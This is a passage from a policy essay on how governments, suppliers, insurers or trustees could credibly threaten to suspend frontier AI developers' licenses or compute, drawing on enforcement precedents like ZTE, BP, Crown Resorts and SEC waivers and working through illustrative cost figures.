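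JD Supra reported that American companies supplied an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips. The export ban also covered software updates for equipment ZTE had already sold. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), a law firm's client alert, said the ban threatened to put the company out of business.

President Trump then told Commerce in a tweet to find a way to get ZTE running again, according to *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE*. By early June the department had a new settlement that required ZTE to pay $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow against future violations, replace its whole board and senior leadership, and accept compliance officials chosen by the bureau (Thompson Hine, 2018). Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the $400 million. The department called these the harshest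 penalties it had ever imposed in such a case.

The bureau had the evidence and the power to carry out its threat, and it did. But the penalty lasted only about three months, because someone above the bureau wanted a different outcome. A developer judging whether a threat is credible should therefore consider what the least determined person who can overrule its holder would do. ZTE did not stay honest after its first settlement, even though its survival was at stake. The second settlement cost ZTE's owners at most $1.4 billion, but under it the people who had been running the company lost their jobs.

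#### BP

BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. In November 2012, after BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred it from new federal contracts. The EPA suspended 25 BP companies in all, but existing agreements continued, according to the National Law Review (2014).

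BP sued, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the court to declare the exclusion unlawful. The case ended in March 2014 with an agreement that made BP eligible again and let the EPA take corrective action if BP broke the terms. The agreement also resolved matters arising from the 2007 and 2009 pollution convictions of two other BP companies (EPA, 2014). Within a week of regaining its eligibility, BP won 24 oil tracts with bids totaling $41.6 million (PBS, *BP wins two dozen oil bids after EPA lifts ban*, 2014).

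BP's exclusion lasted 16 months, several times as long as ZTE's, probably because the government lost much less by maintaining it. The government still received whatever BP had already contracted to supply, and it could buy from other oil companies instead of signing new contracts with BP.

#### Crown Resorts

Crown's Melbourne casino is the clearest case of an authority deciding not to close a plainly unfit company. In 2021 the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, an official inquiry in the Australian state of Victoria, found that Crown had ignored or helped money laundering, underpaid its casino tax, exploited problem gamblers and misled its regulator. The commission's *Overview* says the only finding open to it was that the company was unsuitable to hold its license.

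In *The path to suitability*, the inquiry considered what action to take against Crown. The law allowed suspension or cancellation of the license, or a fine of up to 1 million Australian dollars, which the inquiry dismissed as inadequate. Crown's directors had their lawyers write to the responsible minister, warning of loan defaults and a threat to more than 11,000 jobs. The inquiry called the letter "the height of 'chutzpah'" and thought its warnings were overstated, since somebody would buy such a profitable casino. It still decided against immediate cancellation because the state's economy, already weakened by the pandemic, might suffer, and because Crown seemed willing and able to reform.

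In a 1983 report, before Victoria had a legal casino, Xavier Connor warned that the power to cancel a casino's license might be less effective than it seemed, because cancellation would hurt tourism and jobs. He still wanted the law to include that power.

The inquiry also rejected suspension. Separating the casino from the hotels and restaurants around it would have taken months, and staff working on reform might have ended up working for a temporary manager. Suspension would also have lowered the price at which James Packer's company, Crown's dominant shareholder, could sell its shares. The inquiry blamed that company and was forcing it to sell, but did not want to reduce the value of its shares.

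Instead, Victoria appointed a supervisor, called a Special Manager, for two years. The inquiry proposed letting the supervisor order the board to act or to stop acting, at Crown's expense. If the regulator was not "clearly satisfied" at the end that Crown had reformed, the license would end automatically.

In March 2024 the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission found Crown fit to keep its casino license. By then Crown had a new board and a new owner, the investment company Blackstone, and had been fined $250 million (Australian), according to the commission's *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024). It had also agreed with the federal financial-crime agency on a court penalty of $450 million, shared with its casino in Perth. The commission had meanwhile prepared, at Crown's expense, to hand the casino to another operator if it found Crown unfit.

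Gamblers were probably better protected afterward, but the deterrent effect is less clear. The inquiry cited an English court's warning that if owners can run a casino disgracefully, profit from it and then sell the company to respectable buyers, cancellation loses much of its force. Crown's old owners did sell to such buyers. The scandal may have lowered the price, but they did not lose the license's whole value.

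### How often regulators punish large firms

Four cases are too few to give a rate, and cases become famous partly because they are unusual. Daniels collected figures on how rarely American agencies use their biggest powers. As of 2012, the Federal Communications Commission had never revoked a commercial broadcaster's license over the content of its programs. The EPA vetoed 13 permits to fill wetlands between 1972 and 2010, while the Army Corps of Engineers processed more than 1.3 million applications between 1988 and 2010 alone.

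A threat may rarely be carried out because it works so well that nobody tests it. Daniels learned as a student that the EPA's veto hardly mattered, but a few months into legal practice worked on a case that depended on the agency's threat to use it. Yale Law School barred military recruiters for years because the armed forces excluded gay people, but gave in when the Defense Department threatened the whole university's federal funding, about $300 million a year. Two smaller law schools that had little federal funding kept their bans and lost it.

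Knowing how many companies broke a rule and kept their privileges helps distinguish a threat that works from an empty one. Data on American securities enforcement come close to this figure. A company that commits fraud or certain other offenses automatically loses some privileges, such as a fast track for selling new securities, unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) grants a waiver. Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) reports law professor Urska Velikonja's findings on all 1,620 SEC settlements from fiscal 2008 to 2017. Of these, 762 should have triggered a disqualification. The SEC waived it in 197 cases (26%), mostly for very large firms. Nearly all of the 565 cases without a waiver involved smaller firms or individuals.

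JPMorgan Chase settled seven such cases, paying $2.26 billion in fines, and got a waiver every time. Bank of America did almost as well, but in 2014 it lost the fast track and had to accept a monitor to keep another privilege. One securities lawyer told Roll Call that losing the fast track costs a big bank perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars in paperwork. If regulators often spare large firms a penalty that small, they seem unlikely to readily impose one that would close the business.

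Large firms may have received more waivers because they have better compliance departments, or because it can seem unfair to punish a whole bank for what a few employees did. Small firms may also have asked for waivers less often. But Winters, in *Reframing the SEC’s Disqualification Waiver Decision-Making Process*, points out that many waivers went to repeat offenders and came at about the same time as the settlement. That looks more like part of a bargain than a separate judgment about whether the firm had earned its privileges back.

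Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Two language models classified the incidents, many of which were small. Often nobody had the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system, so the figure is weak evidence of whether someone with both would use them.

### Ways to make the threat believable

#### Graduated sanctions

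Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, two scholars of regulation, described enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion and warnings, moves up through penalties if the company does not respond, and keeps the most severe sanction for the top. Each step makes the next more believable, because a regulator that has already issued a warning, a fine and a short suspension has shown that it is willing to escalate.

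Agencies that have only severe penalties available tend to do nothing. When a charity engaged in political campaigning, the US tax authority long had few options besides ignoring it or revoking the charity's tax exemption, and it mostly ignored the campaigning. Congress eventually gave the agency milder penalties.

The enforcement pyramid is weak at both ends. Daniels notes that the severe sanctions in Ayres and Braithwaite's examples were credible threats. If nobody believes the regulator would use the sanction at the top, a rich company can stop responding to the one just below it. At the bottom, a regulator that always starts gently lets every firm cheat once at the risk of only a small penalty. Suppose the regulator catches half of all breaches, and the first penalty is a $3 billion fine and an order to take the $30 billion precaution. Cheating then costs the firm $16.5 billion on average,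 compared with $30 billion for complying, so it cheats. The regulator needs to be able to start with a harsher penalty, such as suspending any developer that hid a breach.

A slow climb may also suit AI badly, because a developer could release several models while the regulator worked its way up.

#### Suspending one model

The 18-day suspension in June 2026 shows that the threat of a brief, narrow withdrawal can be credible. But Anthropic lost little from it, and a threat of the same size would not persuade a developer to take an expensive precaution.

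A holder does better with a sanction that hurts the developer much more than it hurts everyone else. Blocking the developer's next model while leaving the current ones running should do this, because customers keep what they have and shareholders lose some of the future growth they have paid for. BP's exclusion similarly barred it from future contracts but left existing ones in place.

Blocking a model's release gives rivals time to catch up, which will worry a government if the rivals are foreign. It also does nothing about a dangerous model already in use, and the developer might still use the blocked model internally.

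#### A supervisor

A supervisor with power over the board, like Crown's, keeps the service running and can stop further breaches. It also lets the government punish the people responsible. ZTE and Crown both lost their boards and senior managers, with little or no loss to their customers. Founders who value control of their company might fear a supervisor more than a fine.

When a supervisor replaces a company's managers, the owners keep most of their money, so the deterrent depends on how much the managers dislike losing their jobs. The supervisor also has to understand the work. Many firms can run a casino or look for money laundering, but few people outside the leading developers could judge whether a training run is safe, and many of those with the expertise have worked for the company or its rivals.

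#### Automatic triggers

If whoever holds the stake cannot be relied on to revoke it, a law can make revocation automatic. Schelling compared this to a tripwire, which should be plainly visible and hard to trip by accident. The law could, for example, bar a developer from releasing new models as soon as it fails to give an agreed evaluator access. It could also let private citizens sue an agency that fails to enforce the rule, as some American environmental laws do.

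In Victoria's version, Crown's license would end unless the regulator decided in Crown's favor and published its reasons. Otherwise, forgiving Crown would have been the easy course for the regulator. Having another operator ready made it more plausible that the license would end.

Someone can usually switch off an automatic trigger, though. The SEC's disqualifications took effect automatically unless it granted a waiver. By 2011, Congress and the executive branch had postponed the US deadline for stricter state driver's licenses three times. A legislature could repeal a trigger the week before it was due to close a major developer, or a president could intervene, as Trump did for ZTE. The trigger still helps because someone has to act publicly to rescue the company, but it helps less as rescues become more common.

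Automatic triggers also remove the chance to spare a company that does not deserve punishment. Andersen's conviction was a mistake in law, and nobody could undo its effects. This is a reason to attach automatic triggers to breaches that are easy to check, such as a missed deadline, and to sanctions that the holder can reverse, such as a block on the next release.

#### Customers who can switch

Closing a developer does less harm when its customers can easily move to another supplier. Governments could require hospitals, power companies and their own agencies to keep a second model ready and test it from time to time. Easy switching also increases the developer's loss, since customers who leave for a month may not come back.

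Rivals need spare chips to take on a suspended developer's customers, and Anthropic ran short of chips in early 2026. Rivals might be able to rent some of the suspended developer's idle chips, but moving their software over would take time. Competition also reduces what a developer stands to lose, as it did for American banks. If every developer has skipped the same precaution, customers cannot switch to a safer one.

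### Three developers

The outcome of the game differs for a small developer, a dominant one, and a dominant one that the state relies on. The figures below are again invented. The small developer is worth $20 billion and could skip a $3 billion precaution that prevents $50 billion of harm on average. The other two are each worth $1,000 billion and could skip the same $30 billion precaution as before. The table leaves out settlements and the effect on other developers.

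| Developer | Holder's cost of revoking | Holder's cost of forgiving | What the holder does after a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | $5 billion | $50 billion | Revokes |
| Dominant, with customers who can switch | $150 billion | $200 billion | Revokes, but only just |
| Dominant, and the state relies on it | $300 billion | $200 billion | Forgives |

The small developer should believe the threat, because few people would miss the company and the SEC's record suggests that regulators are much readier to disqualify small firms than large ones. But as in the earlier example of a company this size, the precaution is worth buying only if the chance of getting caught exceeds 15%.

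With the dominant developer, whether the threat would be carried out depends on details that neither side can measure. If customers are slower to switch than the holder hoped, the cost of carrying it out rises from $150 billion to $250 billion and the threat is no longer credible. The developer therefore has every reason to encourage the belief that switching would be slow. Without breaking any safety rule, it can sign up hospitals, build its models into other companies' products and commission studies of how many jobs would be lost.

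The third developer, the firm from the start of the section, can ignore the threat of full revocation because the state would be closing its own supplier. Making the firm's license more valuable would not make the threat more effective.

The holder might carry out a narrower threat. Suppose that blocking the developer's next model for six months would cost the developer $100 billion, a tenth of its value, and the holder $40 billion. Forgiving the breach would still cost the holder $200 billion, so it would go through with the block. The developer would then take the $30 billion precaution if it thought the chance of a block was above 30%. The threat of full revocation would have needed only a 3% chance, but no one would have believed it. When the state cannot do without a company, the holder therefore has to make the milder penalty more certain, which here means having inspectors who catch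 at least one breach in three.

A company racing for a decisive lead could still find the gamble worthwhile. In the earlier example, the lead and the savings from skipping the precaution were together worth $280 billion to the company, far more than the $100 billion loss from a block. But a block also holds back the model the company needs to win the lead, so if inspectors find the breach before the release, the block can remove part of the incentive as well as punish the breach.

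## Who could be trusted to hold the stake

A holder willing to revoke a permission after a breach may also be willing to revoke it when there has been no breach, to get something else from the developer. This risk doesn't arise in the earlier examples because the holder is assumed never to gain from revoking.

### A hostage the holder does not want

Oliver Williamson, the economist who called such stakes hostages, studied this risk in a 1983 article that he reworked for *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In his model, a supplier buys equipment that is useful for only one customer, and the customer hands over something it will lose if it cancels its order. The hostage can be worth different amounts to the customer and the supplier. Money is worth the same to both, so it deters the customer and pays for the wasted equipment. But a supplier that can keep the money has a reason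 to provoke a cancellation, for example by following the letter of the contract while holding back information the customer needs.

If the hostage only has to show that the customer is reliable, it does not need to be worth anything to the supplier. In Williamson's example, a king who loves his two daughters equally and has to send one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her.

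A safety stake is closer to the king's case. Its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, so it does not have to compensate the holder. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) shows that a hostage can make a promise believable even if it is worthless to the other side, as long as losing it would hurt the giver more than breaking the promise would help. An employee who buys a house near a new job gives this kind of hostage, because quitting for a distant job would mean moving again, even though the employer gains nothing from the employee's moving costs.

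A license fits this description when a disinterested regulator holds it, because the regulator cannot use or sell a suspended license. Cloud capacity does not fit, because a supplier that takes it back can rent it to someone else or train its own models on it. Williamson thought the danger was greatest when the supplier could use what it kept to enter the customer's market. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are already in Anthropic's market.

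However, a holder that gains nothing by seizing the stake may not seize it. *The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, tells the story of John Marshall, a baron in England's 12th-century civil war, who promised to surrender a castle to King Stephen and handed over his son as a guarantee. Marshall then used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. By then, Stephen would have gained nothing by killing the boy and had come to like him, so he let him live.

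The revocation game from earlier can include both dangers. As before, R is what revoking costs the holder and F is what forgiving a breach costs it. Let G be the holder's private gain from revoking, such as rent from another customer or the satisfaction of punishing a critic. After a breach, the holder revokes if R is less than F + G. If there was no breach, it revokes if R is less than G. It behaves properly in both situations only if

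G < R < F + G

Suppose that revoking the $1,000 billion firm's license would cost the holder $100 billion and forgiving its breach would cost the holder $200 billion. A holder with no private gain from revoking does so only after a breach. If the private gain is $120 billion, the holder revokes whether or not the firm has breached.

Some self-interest can help when revoking is more expensive. If the cost of revoking, R, is $300 billion, as it is for the developer that the state relies on, a holder who gains nothing privately from revoking forgives a breach. A holder who gains $150 billion revokes after a breach but does not revoke if the firm has complied.

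A holder behaves properly only when R falls within a range as wide as F. If the holder does not mind the breach at all, F is zero, and it will either always revoke, whether or not the firm has cheated, or never revoke. The most important thing about a holder is therefore how much it would lose, or believe it would lose, from an unsafe developer.

### Seven possible holders

A trustworthy holder should pass five tests:

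1. It can detect a breach.
2. It is willing to act on one.
3. It gains nothing by acting wrongly.
4. It has legal authority to act, and someone can review what it does.
5. The developer cannot capture it, meaning win it over through money, jobs, lobbying or dependence.

None of the obvious candidates passes all five. The judgments below are rough, and the government rows describe the United States.

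| Holder | Detects a breach | Willing to act | Gains nothing by acting wrongly | Authority and review | Hard to capture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive department | Yes, if it employs expert testers | Yes, as in 2026 | No, officials may want other concessions | Broad powers, but courts may defer to it | Partly, since it may depend on the developer's models |
| Independent agency | Yes, with enough staff | Probably, though less so against large firms | Yes, if the president cannot fire its heads | Yes, if Congress grants it | Partly, since its experts come from the industry |
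| Court | No, others must bring the evidence | Yes, once someone sues | Yes | Yes, with appeals | Yes |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Partly, it sees usage but not safety tests | Seldom, it would lose a customer | No, it can reuse the capacity | By contract only | No, it may own shares in the developer |
| Insurer | Partly, through audits | Only where its own money is at risk | Mostly, since it loses the premium | By contract only | Partly, since the developer can choose a laxer one |
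| Industry body | Yes, its members know the work | Doubtful, members may want the same leniency | No, members are rivals | By contract, with antitrust risk | No, the developer is a member |
| International body | Only with inspectors or special chips | Doubtful, states protect their own firms | Partly, since states compete too | None today | Mostly |

### American agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

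O'Gara and colleagues favor government oversight of large-scale AI computing because government bodies are less likely than companies to put commercial incentives ahead of safety. That is a good reason to prefer a regulator to a cloud company, but governments also have noncommercial incentives, which largely drove the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The usual way to keep politics out of such decisions is an independent agency, whose heads the president can dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. ControlAI wants its licensing commission to have this protection, but the US Supreme Court has made that much harder. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause in March 2025, and the Court upheld the firing six to three on June 29, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*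 (2026), the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent regulators at will. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a separate decision the same day.

The law professor Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a commission to regulate AI, probably with five members, so that several people deliberate over each decision. He sees a good case for making it independent to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to do so. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to fire members without cause. The promise would be unenforceable, but he thinks it could still matter.

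It would have the same weakness as a developer's voluntary safety policy. A president would be most tempted to break it when a commissioner refused to do something the president badly wanted, which is when independence matters most.

Congress is considering a different kind of holder, a new regulator inside the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, that would each create such a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Commerce suspended Anthropic's models in June. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary at any time, so a regulator there could have excellent staff and still have to follow the White House's wishes.

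Federal judges are harder to pressure because they serve for life. They have nothing to gain from a developer's loss, but they cannot inspect a data center, and they act only when someone brings a case. A law could therefore have an agency investigate and a court decide whether to revoke. Anthropic's June proposal included this as an option for lawmakers.

A court's protection depends on how closely it examines the agency's reasons. CCIA quotes Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon's case against Anthropic rested on an "empty invocation of national security". The D.C. Circuit, reviewing the same decision by the defense secretary under the other law, said that such assessments called for "more deference". A judge who defers on every technical question adds little to the agency's own judgment. A statute could tell judges to decide for themselves whether the breach happened and defer only on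 how dangerous it was.

Other countries can still create independent regulators. The European Commission, which can already order a model off the European market, does not answer to any single head of government. It might have a different bias, since most of the companies it would restrict are foreign.

### Suppliers, insurers and rivals

Private holders mostly fail because they would lose little from a breach. In the running example, skipping the $30 billion precaution adds $200 billion to the average harm to society. A cloud company bears almost none of this beyond its share of the general damage, unless a court holds it liable for renting out the chips. Its F is near zero, so it will tend to keep a careless customer that pays well and drop a careful one if somebody else offers more. It also has a reason to be lenient if it owns part of the developer and a reason to be harsh if it competes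 with it. There is no reason to expect these incentives to cancel out, or to make its decisions depend on safety.

An insurer cares about the risk, but only up to the limit of its policy. If it would pay at most $20 billion, the extra percentage point of risk costs it $200 million on average, a thousandth of the expected harm to society. It also holds a stake only if the developer must be insured, as Weil's proposal would require. Competition between insurers protects the developer from unreasonable demands, but also lets it look for the least demanding insurer.

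Rivals would normally welcome a competitor's suspension for commercial reasons. Ben Gil Friedman's proposal to make frontier developers jointly liable would give them a better reason to care about the competitor's risks. Suppose there are four rivals, each also worth $1,000 billion, and a disaster would bankrupt them all. The extra percentage point of risk then gives them a combined expected loss of $40 billion. Friedman expects jointly liable developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and outside audits, and perhaps insure one another. Large American law firms already insure themselves jointly, although they compete for clients. A similar arrangement for AI developers could offer basic cover to those that met minimum standards and more cover to those that exceeded them.

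Such a body would know more about training models than any regulator, and the threat of losing cover would be a real stake. But the members' gain from excluding a rival could be much larger than $40 billion. They might also go easy on one another if they had all skipped the same precaution. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust review, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove the doubt. An exemption would make it more important that outsiders could check whether the body was excluding a competitor for safety reasons.

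### Sharing the decision between governments

An international holder would matter most if countries agreed to limit AI development together. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find or create an organization that all the major powers would trust with such authority. They propose building much of the enforcement into AI chips instead. A second processor, sealed in with each chip, would check what the chip was doing and could block it from breaking agreed rules. The processor's design would be public so every country could inspect it.

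The renewable chip licenses described earlier could also require signatures from several governments. Petrie and colleagues mention rules that would accept a signature from any one government in a group, or require signatures from a majority or all of them.

The choice changes who can abuse the system. Suppose there are five governments, and each wrongly refuses to sign for a well-behaved developer 10% of the time and wrongly signs for one that has broken the rules 30% of the time. If they decide independently, the results are:

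| Signatures required | Chance that a well-behaved developer loses its license | Chance that a rule-breaker keeps its license |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 83% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 16% |
| All five | 41% | 0.2% |

If any one of the five governments can sign alone, it can rescue its own national champion, and if all five must sign, a single hostile government can shut down a foreign company. A majority rule guards tolerably well against both. Allies would probably vote together, though, so five governments offer less protection than the calculation suggests.

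Applying the same rules to everyone would also help. Petrie and colleagues point out that a rule built into all chips gives its author little arbitrary power over any one company, unlike a license that an authority can refuse case by case. They also warn that whoever sets the rules for the chips could control how the chips are used very cheaply.

### How hold-up works

Hold-up happens when a holder uses the stake to extract concessions unrelated to the promise the stake secures. The holder usually does not have to carry out its threat. Suppose a cloud supplier can end a developer's contract and would earn $1 billion more by renting the chips to somebody else, while moving would cost the developer $5 billion. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than a cutoff would, so the supplier can demand one even though the developer has done nothing wrong. The supplier might ask for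 a higher rent, early access to new models or a promise not to buy chips elsewhere.

If G is smaller than R, the demand is a bluff. But the developer has to guess both values, and it may make a concession rather than find out.

A holder can also disguise hold-up as enforcement. It can provoke a breach, as in Williamson's example of withheld information, or read a vague rule more broadly when it wants something. It can also delay its decision, because a suspended company will offer more each week to get its permission back.

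Shavell's *Contractual Holdup* (2007) reviews how the law already limits hold-up between private parties. Courts can refuse to enforce agreements made under duress, in bad faith or on unconscionable terms, and some governments cap what tow-truck and taxi drivers may charge. Shavell suggests that preventing hold-up is a general reason for the state to intervene in new contracts. These rules would give a developer some protection from its cloud company. They would probably help less against a government, which can describe a developer's concession as a voluntary commitment and has a general power to regulate.

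Fear of hold-up also weakens the stake before anyone makes a threat, because it gives developers another reason to spread their computing across several suppliers. A company that expects political trouble might keep data centers abroad or, more simply, avoid criticizing the government.

### Rules that would bind the holder

The main argument against giving officials a formal stake is that they would use it to punish companies for political reasons. Londoño (2026) makes this case in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He expects an agency with the power to approve AI models to punish companies that are out of political favor, as he believes the Food and Drug Administration has sometimes done by imposing extra reviews on drugs. Such punishment also hurts a company's employees and investors. He thinks the risk is higher for AI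 because people use it to write and speak, so a government could try to influence what models express.

The best reply is that the government already has this power. It used an export rule to suspend one developer's models and a procurement law to exclude the same developer from Pentagon work, though Congress designed neither for that purpose. If Congress refuses to pass a licensing law, the government keeps those powers without published standards for using them. Londoño largely accepts this. He calls the current arrangement a licensing system in disguise and thinks it is worse than a formal one, because companies cannot easily find out its terms or dispute its decisions. He wants Congress to create a narrow licensing system by statute, less burdensome than the FDA's.

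The reply only works if the new rules replace the old powers. If a law created a careful licensing procedure but left the export rule in place, an official who wanted to punish a company would use the export rule, which has fewer safeguards. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to suspend a domestic model on safety grounds, perhaps with a short emergency exception. A president could still pressure a company by other means, such as tax audits or threats to its customers.

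Clear legal authority also carries a risk, because it makes revoking a license easier for the stake's holder, which lowers R whether or not the developer has cheated. Good safeguards should make revocation harder when there has been no breach while keeping it easy after one.

Published triggers do this best. If a rule sets a deadline for giving testers access to a new model, an official who accuses a developer of breaking it has to point to a missed date. Conner's complaint that the current federal framework remains unpublished matters here as well as for deterrence, because a company cannot show that it obeyed a rule it cannot read. Narrow triggers miss some dangerous conduct, so a law might add a broad one for emergencies, with suspensions that lapse unless a court upholds them, as Anthropic proposed.

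A separate technical body should decide whether a breach occurred, so that an official who wants a concession cannot declare a breach, and the testers who declare one cannot forgive it in exchange for something. Londoño wants officials to publish their reasons, so that companies and scientists can criticize them.

Having a technical body make findings and an official decide on suspensions does not prevent selective enforcement. The official could receive the same finding about two developers and suspend only the unfriendly one. The technical body could publish every finding, including those that led to no action, so anyone could compare how the government treated different developers. It would have to delay publishing findings that describe security flaws until the developer had fixed the flaws.

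Deadlines limit what an official can gain by stalling. The law could require the regulator to list, on the day a suspension begins, the steps the developer must take to have it lifted. Once the developer reports that it has taken them, the regulator would have ten days to decide. If the regulator misses that deadline, the permission could return automatically unless a judge sees evidence that the danger remains and grants a single extension.

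The right to appeal is most useful when appeals are quick. Anthropic's suspension ended before any court had ruled on it. A developer losing several billion dollars a month will often accept unreasonable terms in the second week, even if it would win its appeal in the sixth. The appeal process therefore has to include a fast hearing on whether the suspension should continue until the appeal is decided.

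### Pledging a stake without a law

A developer can sign a contract that puts some of its own compute at risk without waiting for Congress. Raub notes that a hostage can also act as a signal, since somebody who does not expect to break a promise risks less by posting one. A developer that pledged its compute might therefore get easier terms from insurers and customers, or more trust from regulators. No frontier developer appears to have signed such a pledge, although Elon Musk claimed a right of this kind over the data center that SpaceX leases to Anthropic.

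Licenses and government contracts are poorly suited to a private pledge, because only a government can suspend a license and only an agency can decide what it buys. Compute is the best candidate for one because private companies already hold it.

Suppose a developer signs a five-year compute contract of the kind suggested earlier, for capacity costing $1 billion a month. If it denies an outside evaluator access to a new model, it gets a month's grace and then loses capacity a tenth at a time.

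#### Who writes the rule

The developer and the supplier could copy a few checkable promises from the developer's published safety framework, in the version in force on the day they sign. Left to write the rules itself, the developer would choose ones it could easily meet, and the supplier, as a competitor, might choose ones that nobody could meet. The contract would hold the developer to the copied promises for five years, even if it later revised the framework. If a promise became outdated and burdensome, an independent panel could replace it with one it judged at least as strict.

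*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper about agreements between AI agents, offers two ideas that would work well here. A remedy should have a trigger that someone can confirm from records and an existing way to carry it out. Before signing, the parties should also write down each assumption they cannot prove, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. In a compute contract, the main assumption would be that the developer had told the evaluator about every frontier model it had trained. The developer would be responsible for that assumption, and hiding a model would be a breach with no one-month grace period.

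#### Who pays

An evaluator who depends on the developer for next year's fee has a reason to overlook problems. The developer could instead deposit all five years' fees when it signs, in an amount that doesn't depend on the findings, and give up the right to dismiss the evaluator. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, so there should be more evaluators to choose from by then.

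The rent on withdrawn chips needs as much attention, because it decides whether the supplier gains from a breach. Each tenth of the capacity costs $100 million a month. The supplier's gain or loss depends on the contract and the market:

| Contract terms for a withdrawn tenth | If chips are scarce and others would pay 30% more | If nobody else wants the chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer stops paying, supplier may rent the chips out | Gains $30 million a month | Loses $100 million a month |
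| Developer keeps paying, supplier may rent the chips out | Gains $130 million a month | No change |
| Developer keeps paying, supplier must lend the chips to researchers for free | No change | No change |

Under the last set of terms, the supplier neither gains nor loses rent, so the chips are a hostage that it has no rental incentive to seize. They also need not go to waste, since academic researchers or government testers could use them. The supplier would still benefit as a competitor if the developer's customers left, and no contract can remove that benefit entirely.

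The developer would lose more than the rent, since Anthropic earned about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, losing a tenth of this contract's capacity would cost $170 million a month in revenue, and losing another tenth every month would bring the total to about $9 billion after ten months. If the developer thought there was a 50% chance that the evaluator would catch a breach and the dispute would last that long, it would spend up to $4.5 billion to comply. That would pay for a lot of testing and security, but not for the $30 billion precaution.

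The developer could reduce its loss by renting chips elsewhere. To prevent this, it could put the same term in its contracts with all its main suppliers, so that a single finding by the evaluator would trigger it in every contract. Offering the term to each supplier separately should raise fewer antitrust problems than an agreement among the suppliers.

#### Who may waive it

If the supplier can waive the penalty, the developer will buy a waiver. The supplier loses almost nothing by forgiving a breach, so it would accept a fraction of the $9 billion. The contract should therefore leave the supplier no choice. The supplier must withdraw capacity when it receives the evaluator's certificate of a breach and restore it when the evaluator certifies that the developer has corrected the breach.

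The evaluator can issue a mistaken certificate, and a hospital might depend on the capacity the supplier would cut. An arbitrator with technical knowledge could overturn the certificate or exempt capacity that serves critical users, and publish the reasons. Williamson recommends such third parties for contracts whose parties cannot foresee everything. He also suggests that both sides put something at risk. The supplier could agree to repay a year's rent if it cut capacity without a certificate or provoked the breach itself.

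*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends narrowing an AI agent's authority, rather than ending it, where full termination would cause large losses. It also has the parties agree in advance on notice and correction periods. A compute contract could apply the same approach by withdrawing chips used for training first and chips serving customers last, if the supplier can tell the two uses apart.

#### What stops both sides from amending it

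Two parties to a contract can normally change it whenever they both agree. This is the weakest point of a private pledge, because both would want to change it after a breach. The developer would want its chips back, and the supplier would want to keep a large customer happy.

A trustee, an organization with a legal duty to uphold the promise on the public's behalf, could sign the contract as a third party, so that the safety terms could not change without its consent. It could also sue a supplier that ignored a certificate. The developer should not be able to appoint or dismiss the trustee's directors after signing. A trustee might still give in to pressure, especially if told that thousands of jobs were at risk, so a one-year public notice period for any weakening of the terms would give customers, insurers and regulators time to object.

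Lenders and insurers could help by making the safety terms a condition of their own contracts. A developer that removed the terms would have to repay its loans early or lose its insurance. Lenders and insurers would probably agree only if they thought the terms protected their money.

Special chips might eventually remove the need for a trustee. Petrie and colleagues describe "binding commitments", in which an owner sets its chips to follow certain rules for a fixed period. The owner cannot undo the setting, and others can verify that it is in place. To avoid gaps, the owner could promise to renew each commitment some time before it expired, so that a failure to renew would give everyone a warning.

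Until such chips exist, a pledge can last only as long as the contract that contains it. Either side could escape the pledge by ending the contract and signing a new one without the safety terms. The five-year contract would therefore have to rule out early termination, whether by notice or by mutual agreement, unless the trustee consented. Anthropic's lease from SpaceX could not support a five-year pledge, because either company will soon be free to leave it at short notice.
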